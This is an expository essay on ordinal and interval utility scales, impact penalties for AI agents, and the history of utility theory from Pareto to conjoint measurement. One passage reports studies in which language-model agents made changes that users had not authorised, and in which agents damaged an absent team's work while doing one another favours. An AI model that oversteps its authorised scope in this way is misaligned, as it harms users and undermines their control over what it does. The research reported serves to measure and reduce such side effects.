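# Ordinal Preservation in Utility and Impact Functions: When Two Scales Lead to the Same Ranking of Plans

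## Plans, rankings and the numbers that represent them

A utility function assigns a number to each course of action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists use utility functions to describe people's choices, and engineers use them to steer the choices of artificial agents. An impact function assigns each course of action a number, zero or greater, that measures the size of its side effects. Changing the numbers preserves order if whatever scored higher still scores higher and whatever tied still ties. How much an order-preserving change can alter an agent's behavior depends on how the agent uses the numbers.

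Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Suppose it has three plans: wait, which leaves the box where it is; detour, which carries the box round the vase; and direct, which goes straight through and breaks it. Two engineers score the plans by how well they get the box moved. One of them writes down the scores u, the other the scores v. They agree on the impacts I. (All the numbers are invented.)

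| Plan | u | v | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 7 | 10 | 4 |

If the robot takes the plan with the highest utility, it goes direct and breaks the vase whether it uses u or v. If the engineers subtract impact from utility first, the robot's choice depends on the scale, even though u and v rank the three plans in the same order. With u, the totals are 0, 5 and 3, so the robot takes the detour. With v, they are 0, 0 and 6, so it goes direct and breaks the vase.

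### Rankings and utility functions

A plan is any course of action that an agent can choose. The mathematics needs only a finite set of plans, not the details of each one. A ranking compares plans two at a time. It is complete if, for any two plans A and B, A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, or both, in which case they tie. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.

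People's actual preferences can be incomplete or intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone whose ranking is incomplete because they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. It also describes a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer. Whether this makes her irrational is open to dispute, since the argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of what has happened before. But no numbers can represent her preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

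A utility function u represents a ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. On a finite set, every complete and transitive ranking has such a function, and no other ranking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states this result as its first theorem. One way to build the function is to assign each plan the number of plans it is at least as good as, including itself. Wait gets 1, detour gets 2 and direct gets 3. If A is strictly better than B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A gets the higher number. Tied plans get equal numbers.

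Any ranking of a finite set of plans can be represented by numbers. Fishburn, in *Ordinal measurement*, shows that this still holds if the options can be listed in an endless sequence, but that it can fail for larger sets. One example is the ranking that orders the points of a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. Each value of the first coordinate would need its own interval of utilities, and each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are fewer rational numbers than values of the first coordinate.

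### Ordinal and interval scales

An order-preserving transformation replaces the scores with new ones and keeps every strict comparison and every tie. Going from u to v preserves order, since 0, 6, 7 becomes 0, 1, 10. Rounding u to the nearest ten does not, because it gives 0, 10, 10, which ties detour and direct. Squaring preserves the order of 0, 6 and 7, but it would turn scores of −3, 1 and 2 into 9, 1 and 4, ranking the worst plan first. The transformation only has to be increasing over the scores that the plans actually have.

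A positive affine transformation is much more restricted. It multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each. For example, doubling u and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 17. This doubles every gap but leaves the ratio of the gaps unchanged, so the gap between wait and detour is still six times the gap between detour and direct. In v, the first gap is only a ninth of the second, so no positive affine transformation can turn u into v.

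Narens (1981) defines types of scale by the transformations they allow. On an ordinal scale, any order-preserving transformation of a correct set of numbers gives another correct set. On an interval scale, which economists often call cardinal, only positive affine transformations do. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example of an interval scale. The difference between 41° and 43° equals the difference between 27° and 29°, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit. If u is only ordinal, we can't infer from the values 6 and 7 that direct is slightly better than detour.

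The standard way to get interval information about preferences is from gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok must score 3/4, and if they score 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must score 4. The new scores are four times the old ones plus one. It is a theorem that, when an agent ranks lotteries by their average utility, only affine changes of this kind preserve the ranking.

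### Scores for plans and scores for outcomes

Scoring a plan is easily confused with scoring its outcome. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, explain when the difference doesn't matter. If each plan leads to one known outcome, ranking the outcomes also ranks the plans, because one plan is at least as good as another exactly when its outcome is. If plans only make outcomes more or less likely, a ranking of outcomes is not enough, and the agent needs a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes.

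In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option has equal chances of leading to outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another has equal chances of leading to outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first option ranks higher because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second option's average to 5, so that option now ranks higher.

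So it matters whether one transforms the scores before or after averaging. With the original numbers, squaring the outcome scores first gives averages of 10 and 12.5, which reverses the choice, while squaring the averages gives 9 and 6.25, which preserves it. Once each plan has a single score, an order-preserving transformation cannot change the ranking of plans, however much chance went into computing the scores. The utility function u in the robot example and the impact function I both score plans.

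### What an impact function is for

Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for moving a box will probably break a vase if doing so makes the job even slightly easier. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly treats everything else as unimportant. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the agent could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact.

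Defining that change is hard. If it means distance from the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything too. Comparing the result with what would have happened had the agent done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is a strange baseline for a robot that is halfway through carrying something heavy. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same difficulty, that a designer has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do. It proposes generating the specification of what not to do automatically, by rewarding the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Side effects that make those tasks impossible then reduce its reward.

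Current evidence indicates that the omission matters in practice. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (newer versions have since replaced both), on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the model also made changes the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer.

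The headline figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous, the right response was to ask, and the goal counted as met whatever the model did. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The comparison between models is perhaps more informative. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A utility function based only on whether the task got done would rate the two models about equally.

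However, penalising side effects can also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language model agents could do one another favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the overall rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same amount. Designers therefore have to decide how heavily to weight impact, and they will often not know the right weight in advance.

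### Three kinds of sameness

Let R be the impact allowance, a positive number that sets how much impact the agent may cause in pursuit of utility. One general rule picks the plan with the highest value of u − I/R, and the subtraction in the robot example is the case R = 1. (Another rule treats R as a hard limit on impact.) Under the first rule, a larger R reduces the penalty for a given amount of impact. The statement "these two utility functions amount to the same" could mean at least three things.

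Two utility functions can have the same best plan but rank the other plans differently. The function u ranks the direct route first, the detour second and waiting last. Scores of 7 for the direct route, 6 for waiting and 0 for the detour give the same best plan, but they rank waiting above the detour. If someone blocks the direct route, the robot takes the detour under u and waits under the other scores.

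Two scales might have the same full ranking of plans, as u and v do. An agent that only maximises utility then makes the same choice under either scale, whichever plans are available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction for reward functions, which assign numbers to an agent's individual steps. Two reward functions that put all policies (rules for acting in every state) in the same order also have the same optimal policies, but two with the same optimal policies may order the other policies differently.

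Or they might lead to the same choice at every value of R, with the impacts held fixed. The same ranking does not guarantee this, since u and v lead to different choices at R = 1. Nor does making the same choice at every R guarantee the same ranking. If we lower detour's score in v from 1 to −1, detour falls below wait, so the ranking changes. The robot's choices stay the same at every R, because it never chooses detour under either set of scores.

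### Two meanings of "partition"

A ranking partitions the options into groups of equally good ones, which Fishburn calls indifference classes. In the textbook chapter *Utilities*, two readers score four books, A, B, C and D. Alice gives them 4, 3, 3 and 1, and Bob gives them 4, 2, 2 and 1. Both put A first, B and C together in the middle, and D last, so their scores are equivalent on an ordinal scale. They differ on an interval scale, because Alice places B and C two thirds of the way up from D to A, while Bob places them one third of the way up. A goal gives a cruder grouping. Wellman and Doyle observe that it only separates the states that satisfy it from those that don't, so it offers no way to choose between two plans that both succeed. If the goal is "the box is across the room", a direct route and a detour that both get it there are tied.

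An impact partition divides the positive values of R according to which plans are optimal at each value. Under u, direct has 1 more unit of utility and 3 more units of impact than detour, so the two tie when 3/R = 1, at R = 3, and direct is better above that. The same calculation for detour and wait gives R = 1/6. Wait is therefore optimal below 1/6, detour between 1/6 and 3, and direct above 3. Two plans tie at each boundary, so each boundary value is strictly its own piece of the partition. Under v, wait is optimal below 0.4 and direct is optimal above it, so detour has no interval.

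Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several competing goals, call this kind of division a weight set decomposition. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) assigns to each option the set of non-negative weights, adding up to one, at which that option is optimal. A given R corresponds to a weight of R/(1 + R) on utility and 1/(1 + R) on avoiding impact, so the switch from detour to direct at R = 3 happens where utility has three quarters of the weight.

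## 1906 to 1955: Utility reduced to order, and what choice under risk added

Most economists of the late nineteenth century would have thought that at most one of the scales u and v could be correct. The two rank the robot's plans alike but differ in how much better they rate each plan than the next, and economists took such differences in value to be facts about a person. The idea went back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that extra money is worth less to someone the richer they already are. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces how this principle of diminishing marginal utility became central to consumer theory in the works of Jevons, Menger, Walras and Marshall. Their contemporaries mostly regarded utility as a psychological quantity and argued about how precisely anyone could measure it.

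In his *Manual* of 1906, Vilfredo Pareto stopped treating utility as a quantity and kept only the ranking. Hicks and Allen put his argument into words in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934). A utility function determines which of two baskets of goods a person prefers, but many functions fit the same preferences, because any function that rises whenever the original rises ranks the baskets the same way. If five baskets run from worst to best, the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fit the person's behaviour exactly as well as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7.

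### Claims that lost their meaning

Suppose someone's preferences over bread and wine depend only on the product xy, where x is the number of loaves and y the number of bottles, both positive. Each function in the table increases with xy, so all four represent the same preferences.

| Utility function | Utility of a little more bread, as bread increases | Utility of a little more bread, as wine increases |
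|---|---|---|
| xy | constant | rises |
| log(xy) | falls | constant |
| (xy)² | rises | rises |
| −1/(xy) | falls | falls |

Whether marginal utility diminishes therefore depends on the choice of labels, and the result of the old test for complementary goods does too. Pareto and Edgeworth called two goods complementary if more of one raised the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowered it. By that test, bread and wine are complementary under xy and competitive under −1/(xy). Hicks and Allen give the general reason. If φ is a utility function and F an increasing function, the effect of y on the marginal utility of x under F(φ) is F′(φ)φ_xy + F″(φ)φ_xφ_y, where subscripts denote derivatives. F′ is positive, but F″ can have either sign, and the second term can outweigh the first.

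The ratio of the two marginal utilities is the same, y/x, under all four functions. Hicks and Allen renamed this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, meaning the amount of wine that would just compensate the person for losing a marginal unit of bread. They worried that economists who kept the phrase "marginal utility" would soon go back to discussing one marginal utility by itself.

They also replaced diminishing marginal utility with a condition on this rate. Someone with 4 loaves and 3 bottles, whose product is 12, needs 1 more bottle to make up for losing a loaf, 2 more for the next loaf, and 6 more for the one after that. The rate at which wine has to replace bread increases as bread runs out, and this depends only on the ranking. (Later textbooks usually measure the rate in the other direction and describe it as diminishing.) The right condition was not obvious. Pareto at first also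 required the rate to rise when a person gains wine and loses no bread, which sounds equally like diminishing marginal utility. That extra condition would have wrongly ruled out the existence of inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer.

Giving up measurable utility cost the theory of demand very little. For someone who buys two goods, Hicks and Allen show that the price elasticity of demand for one of them, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one per cent, is

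k × (income elasticity) + (1 − k) × (elasticity of substitution),

where k is the share of income that the person spends on the good. The income elasticity is the percentage change in demand per one per cent rise in income, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily the other good takes its place. Both come from the preference ranking. The formula even covers the odd case in which cheaper bread leads poor households to buy less bread. With invented values of 0.6 for k, −0.8 for the income elasticity and 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution, the total is −0.48 + 0.2 = −0.28, so a fall in price reduces demand.

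Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that utility does not have to be ordinal just because it only represents preferences. That conclusion requires preferences to be only a ranking of options. Someone may also compare differences, for example by judging that the step from tea to coffee is a bigger improvement than the step from water to tea. Such preferences have more structure than a ranking, and a utility function could represent that structure too.

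Pareto remarked that a consumer might compare such steps, but dismissed the comparisons as too imprecise for science. Moscati (2012), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, describes how his remark began the discussion that produced the concept of cardinal utility and was most heated between 1934 and 1938. In Fishburn's example of the basic procedure, a person finds the sum of money that lies halfway in preference between nothing and $100. If the answer is $40, then $40 gets a score halfway between those of nothing and $100, and further halvings fill in the rest of the scale. Franz Alt gave axioms for comparisons of this kind in 1936.

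The ordinalist R. G. D. Allen, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, objected in 1935 that people could express such comparisons only through introspection or by answering questions, not through acts of choice. This seems right as long as the options are baskets of goods that a person gets for certain. A person who picks coffee over tea shows which one they prefer, but not by how much.

### When numbers can represent a ranking

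Pareto's argument starts from a utility function. If we start from a ranking instead, we have to establish whether any function represents it. When the set of plans is finite, each plan's utility can be the number of plans it is at least as good as. In an infinite set that number may be infinite, so a different construction is needed.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the result for countable sets, meaning sets whose members fit into a single list, even an endless one. Treat tied options as one option and write the options as a list a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, in any order. Fix a list of all the rational numbers as well. Give a₁ the score 0. Then take the other options in turn, comparing each new option aₘ with those that already have scores:

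- If aₘ is better than all of them, give it the score m.
- If it is worse than all of them, give it −m.
- Otherwise it falls between two neighbours. Give it the first rational number on the fixed list that lies strictly between their scores.

Such a rational number always exists, because there is one between any two different numbers. Suppose a₂ is better than a₁, and a₃ falls between them. Then a₁ gets 0, a₂ gets 2, and a₃ gets the first rational number on the list that lies between 0 and 2, say 1. Each new option gets a score on the correct side of every earlier option's score, and no score changes later, so the scores reproduce the whole ranking. Conversely, any ranking that has a utility function must be complete and transitive, because the order of the numbers is.

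The choices in this construction are arbitrary, and another list would give other scores. But any two utility functions for the same ranking differ only by an order-preserving transformation. Let u and v both represent the ranking, and define f on the values of u by f(u(A)) = v(A). If two options A and B have the same u-score, they tie in the ranking, so they also have the same v-score, and f is well defined. If u(A) is greater than u(B), then A is ranked above B, so v(A) is greater than v(B), and f is strictly increasing. The proof doesn't require f to be smooth or continuous.

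Uncountable sets need one more condition, which goes back to Gerard Debreu's work in 1954. If we again treat tied options as one, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when some countable set Z of options is dense in the order. Z is dense if, whenever B is better than A and neither belongs to Z, some member of Z lies strictly between them. The rational numbers are such a set for the ordinary number line. Fishburn admits that the condition has no simple intuitive meaning. Roughly, it ensures that a countable set of markers is enough to separate the options.

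The lexicographic order on the plane, which uses the second coordinate only to break ties in the first, fails the condition. Any point between (x, 0) and (x, 1) has first coordinate x, so Z must contain at least one point for every value of x, and there are too many values of x to list.

Giving one consideration absolute priority over another does not cause the failure. If the first coordinate, x, is a whole number and the second, y, is a number from 0 to 1, the function 2x + y represents the lexicographic order. Fishburn also gives a counterexample with only one coordinate, ranking the numbers from −1 to 1 by absolute value and placing each positive number above its negative. Nothing lies between a number and its negative in this ranking, so Z must contain a separate member for each of uncountably many pairs.

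### What gambles add

Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, observes that economists had barely eliminated measurable utility when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived a version of it in their work on games. In their theory, people rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and a mixture of two lotteries L and M gives L with probability p and M with probability 1 − p. In the form Fishburn uses, the theory rests on a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries and two further axioms.

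One condition is independence. If M is better than L, then for any third lottery N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, a lottery that gives M with probability p and N otherwise is better than one that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The usual defence is to imagine a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. On tails the person gets N whatever they chose, and on heads they get the lottery they chose, so they may as well choose the better one.

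Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate the independence axiom. They prefer $500,000 for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. In both pairs the options share an 89% part, which is $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second. In the remaining 11%, the choice is the same in both pairs, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Independence therefore requires a person to choose the same way in both. Allais counted the result against the axiom. Leonard Savage thought that many people, once they saw the inconsistency, would want to change one of their answers.

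The other axiom is continuity, which Fishburn calls the Archimedean axiom. If M is strictly between L and N in preference, then some mixture of L and N is worse than M and another is better. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that any chance of them, however small, is unacceptable. Fishburn's test is a choice between a sure $1 and a gamble that pays $2 unless n flips of a penny all land heads, in which case the player is executed. Someone who would take the sure dollar for every n violates continuity. At n = 100, the chance of execution is about one in 10³⁰, and people accept larger risks when they cross a street.

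One can build the utility function from these axioms. Suppose there is a best outcome and a worst outcome. Every lottery ties with exactly one mixture of the two, and the lottery's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that mixture. If L has utility q and M has utility r, then a mixture that gives L with probability p and M with probability 1 − p ties with one that gives the best outcome with probability pq + (1 − p)r. So the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Applying this outcome by outcome shows that the utility of any lottery is its expected utility, the same weighted average taken over its outcomes.

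Averaging puts a strong restriction on how the numbers can change. Let U and V be two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries alike. By the argument for rankings in general, V(L) = f(U(L)) for some strictly increasing function f. Take lotteries L and M with U(L) = s and U(M) = t, and mix them with probability p on L. Under U the mixture has utility ps + (1 − p)t, so under V it has utility f(ps + (1 − p)t). But V also averages, so the same mixture has V-utility pf(s) + (1 − p)f(t). Therefore

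f(ps + (1 − p)t) = pf(s) + (1 − p)f(t)

for all such s and t and every p from 0 to 1.

This makes f a straight line. Choose two utilities s and t with s less than t. A utility r between them equals (1 − p)s + pt with p = (r − s)/(t − s), and the equation then gives

f(r) = f(s) + (r − s) × (f(t) − f(s))/(t − s).

If r is greater than t, then t is a mixture of s and r, and solving the equation for f(r) shows that it lies on the same line. The same argument applies when r is less than s. The slope is positive because f is increasing, so f is a positive affine transformation. (If all lotteries tie, both functions are constant and the proof is complete.) The utilities of outcomes thus form what the psychologist S. S. Stevens named an interval scale in 1946.

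Squaring doesn't satisfy the equation, so it can reverse a choice between lotteries. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 6 and 10, getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 6, while a fair coin flip between the other two has an expected utility of 5. After squaring, the certain outcome has 36 and the coin flip has 50, so the coin flip ranks higher.

The proof requires the two functions to rank all lotteries the same way, because functions that agree on only a few lotteries may not be affine transformations of each other. Suppose a person ranks only three sure outcomes and the fair coin flips between any two of them. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, the six options have averages of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Raising the 6 to 7 changes the averages to 0, 3.5, 5, 7, 8.5 and 10, which keeps the options in the same order, although no affine transformation takes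 0, 6, 10 to 0, 7, 10. A gamble with a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst is worth 6.5 on both scales, so it ranks above the middle outcome on the first scale and below it on the second.

### Strength of value or attitude to risk

Economists trained in ordinalism were not quite sure what the new utility numbers measured, and this troubled them more than the mathematics did. According to *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016), Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic of the theory, while Milton Friedman, Savage and Jacob Marschak were early supporters.

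A person is indifferent between $40 for certain and a fair coin flip that pays either nothing or $100. If nothing scores 0 and $100 scores 1, then $40 must score 1/2. One explanation is that the person values $40 halfway between nothing and $100, as in the procedure of successive halving, and ranks gambles by their average value. Another is that $40 has only 40% of the value of $100, but the person dislikes risk enough to consider it as good as the gamble. Both explanations lead to the same choices among gambles, so those choices can't separate them.

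Bernoulli made separate claims about how the value of wealth grows, which does not involve chance, and about how to average that value over risks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived their utility numbers from preferences between gambles. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that this made the numbers different from the measurable utility of Jevons and Marshall, despite the shared name. William Baumol went further in 1958, writing in an article that Econlib quotes that the new index was "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical economists' sense.

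Baccelli and Mongin show that Baumol was partly right. If expected utility represents a ranking of lotteries, so does its exponential, or its square when no utility is negative. For ranking, the number assigned to a whole lottery is therefore purely ordinal. The utilities of outcomes are restricted to affine changes, but only as long as lotteries are scored by averaging those utilities. Baccelli and Mongin call such a scale relatively cardinal. It would be absolutely cardinal if the restriction held for every form of representation, which the axioms don't establish.

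The distinction became important in ethics when John Harsanyi used expected utility to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest total well-being. Harsanyi published the theorem behind this defence in 1955, and Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose lotteries are ranked by how good they are overall and, separately, by how good they are for each person, and that all these rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose also that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Then one can choose the individual utility functions so that their sum gives the overall ranking.

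Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being, because each person's utility and well-being need only rank outcomes in the same order. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives two people well-being of 36 each, and another gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Total well-being is higher under the unequal policy (100 against 72), but the sum of utilities is higher under the equal one (12 against 10). The rule that Harsanyi's theorem supports would then rank the equal policy higher. It would give extra weight to people who are badly off, which would make it a rival of utilitarianism.

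Harsanyi replied impatiently to Sen that if everyone agrees that policy should maximise a sum of these utilities, refusing to call them measures of welfare only disguises the fact that one is a utilitarian. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", agrees that this misses Sen's point but thinks Harsanyi had a good reason to miss it. On her account, before decision theory existed, people could say that one life went better than another, but their use of words such as "well-being" did not settle which of several ways of turning that order into sizes was correct. Harsanyi was therefore proposing an exact meaning for a vague word and asking whether utilitarianism was true in that sense, not confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with some other precise quantity.

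Greaves's conclusion about what the older utilitarians meant is tentative. If they already had in mind a definite way of comparing gains in well-being, such as direct judgments of differences, Sen's question has content again. Even if she is right, equal steps in utility are equal steps in well-being only because someone has decided to use the word "well-being" that way, not because choices between gambles have revealed it. She also accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being, with the weights left open, because each person's utility scale can be stretched independently of everyone else's.

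### Rules for risk that need only order

An agent can also choose between lotteries without averaging scores. Under maximin, it chooses the lottery whose worst possible outcome is best. Under quantile maximisation, which the economist Charles Manski analysed in 1988, it fixes a number q between 0 and 1 and chooses the lottery with the best q-quantile, the lowest outcome for which the chance of doing no better is at least q (the median when q = 1/2). Order-preserving transformations, such as squaring positive scores, do not change these choices, because the same outcome is still the worst or still at the q-quantile.

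The table applies the rules to outcomes worth 0, 6 and 10.

| Option | Average | Average after squaring | Worst outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for certain | 6 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 5.1 | 51 | 0 | 10 |

A maximin agent takes the sure 6 on either scale. It would do the same if the chance of 0 were one in a billion, because it considers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. In Fishburn's penny example it takes the dollar at every n, so it violates continuity. John Rawls nevertheless thought maximin was the right rule for people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi had applied expected utility to much the same question and arrived at a sum of utilities instead.

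An agent that maximises the median considers only whether the probability of an outcome is above one half. Raising the chance of 10 from 50% to 51% changes the option from worse than a sure 6 to better, but raising it from 51% to 99% makes no difference. At 51%, the median would still be 10 even if the other outcome were a catastrophe instead of 0.

The agent also violates independence, and not only in contrived cases. It prefers a 51% chance of 10 to a sure 6, but its preference reverses if both options carry the same added 10% risk of yielding 0 instead. The sure 6 becomes a 90% chance of 6, with median 6, and the gamble becomes a 45.9% chance of 10, with median 0.

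Agents that rank lotteries by average utility and order the outcomes the same way will agree on some comparisons, whatever the gaps between their utilities. If the outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the average utility of a lottery equals u₀ plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the chance of getting at least that far. So if one lottery has at least as high a chance as another of reaching each level or better, its average is at least as high under every utility function with that order. This relation, called first-order stochastic dominance, ranks the 51% gamble above the 50% one. It doesn't rank either gamble against the sure 6, which is more likely to reach the middle level and less likely to reach the top. For the fair coin, both differences in probability are one half, so the sure 6 has the higher average exactly when the step from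 worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best. The steps are 6 and 4 on the original scale, so the sure 6 wins there, but they are 36 and 64 after squaring, so the coin wins.

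## 1946 to 1971: Measuring and trading off two quantities at once

Psychologists had their own version of the economists' dispute over what utility numbers measure. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it was possible to measure sensation. Stevens (1946) reports in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that its 19 members still disagreed in 1940. Their test case was the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had helped to create. One member held that any law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations.

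Stevens replied that people assign numbers under different rules, which produce different kinds of scale. He identified nominal and ratio scales in addition to ordinal and interval ones.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Statistic that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football players' numbers | Most common class |
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation | Hardness of minerals | Median |
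| Interval | Any positive affine transformation | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive number | Length, weight | Standard deviation divided by mean |

Each row allows fewer changes than the one above it, so a statistic that is valid on one scale is also valid on the scales below it. Strictly, psychologists should not have averaged scores from most of their scales, which were ordinal. Stevens did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to useful results. Almost fifty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson objected in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who used the typology, for instance to design statistical software, were ignoring the classical criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis.

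### Statements that survive a change of scale

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, applied the same idea to statements. They defined a numerical statement as meaningful if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. Suppose today's maximum temperature is 110°F and yesterday's was 100°F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius (43.3 to 37.8), so "today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is not meaningful unless the scale is named. The ratio of two temperature differences is the same on both scales, so statements about that ratio are meaningful.

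"Plan a is better than plan b" passes this test on an ordinal scale by definition.

Comparing two groups by their average scores requires an interval scale, for the same reason that comparing lotteries by their averages did. Squaring positive scores can reverse which average is higher, but a positive affine transformation changes both averages in the same way and so preserves their order.

The statement "plan a is worth its cost" involves two scales. Here it means that the plan's benefit exceeds its cost, with both measured from what happens if nobody acts. A plan with benefit 6 and cost 4 is worth its cost, but if we record costs in a unit one tenth the size, the cost becomes 40 and the plan is no longer worth it. So the statement fails the test if we can choose the two units separately, even when benefit and cost each have a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes make the same point about adding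 a person's weight to their height. In their view, whether the sum makes sense depends less on the physical nature of weight and height than on which changes the two scales allow.

Ratios of benefit to cost avoid the trouble with units, because changing a unit multiplies every plan's ratio by the same number. An exchange rate also avoids it if we convert the rate along with the units. If we measure impact in a unit one tenth the size, every I in u − I/R becomes ten times as large, and multiplying R by ten restores the old totals. But converting R can't offset every order-preserving change of utility. For example, the detour is the best plan at some values of R under u, but at none under v.

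Suppes and Zinnes concede that a statement might pass their test and still not make sense for another reason. The test also requires knowing the type of scale, which was in dispute for preferences.

### Two interval scales from one ranking

*Theory of Measurement* lists ways to get more than order out of observations. One is a physical counterpart of addition, such as laying rods end to end. Another is to study things that have several independent components. Nobody can lay preferences end to end, but most things people choose between have more than one attribute. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey used this in 1964 in their theory of additive conjoint measurement. (Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960 from topological assumptions.)

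The theory starts from a ranking of pairs (a, p), where a is a level of one attribute and p a level of the other. Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, sets out the four axioms, which in words are:

- The ranking of all the pairs is complete and transitive.
- Given any pair, and any level of one attribute, some level of the other attribute makes a pair that exactly ties with it.
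- If (a, q) is at least as good as (b, r), and (b, p) is at least as good as (c, q), then (a, p) is at least as good as (c, r).
- No difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps will go past any given pair.

The third axiom, cancellation, is easier to understand if we assume what the theory is meant to prove, that a pair's value is the sum of a score for each attribute. Adding the axiom's two premises then puts b and q on both sides, and cancelling them leaves its conclusion. Preferences for gloves violate this axiom. Someone who has one left and one right glove gains nothing from two more left gloves, and nothing from two more right gloves, but gains two usable pairs from getting all four. If left and right gloves had separate scores that added up, the four extra gloves would be worth nothing.

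When the axioms hold, there are scores f for the first attribute and g for the second such that one pair is at least as good as another exactly when its total f + g is at least as high. The scores can be built by comparing trade-offs. In the earlier example, a person's preferences over bread and wine depend only on the product of loaves and bottles. From 1 loaf and 1 bottle, going to 2 loaves is as good as going to 2 bottles, since the product is 2 either way. From 2 loaves and 1 bottle, going to 4 loaves is as good as going to 2 bottles, since the product is 4 either way. Going from 2 loaves to 4 is therefore worth as much as going from 1 bottle to 2, and so as much as going from 1 loaf to 2.

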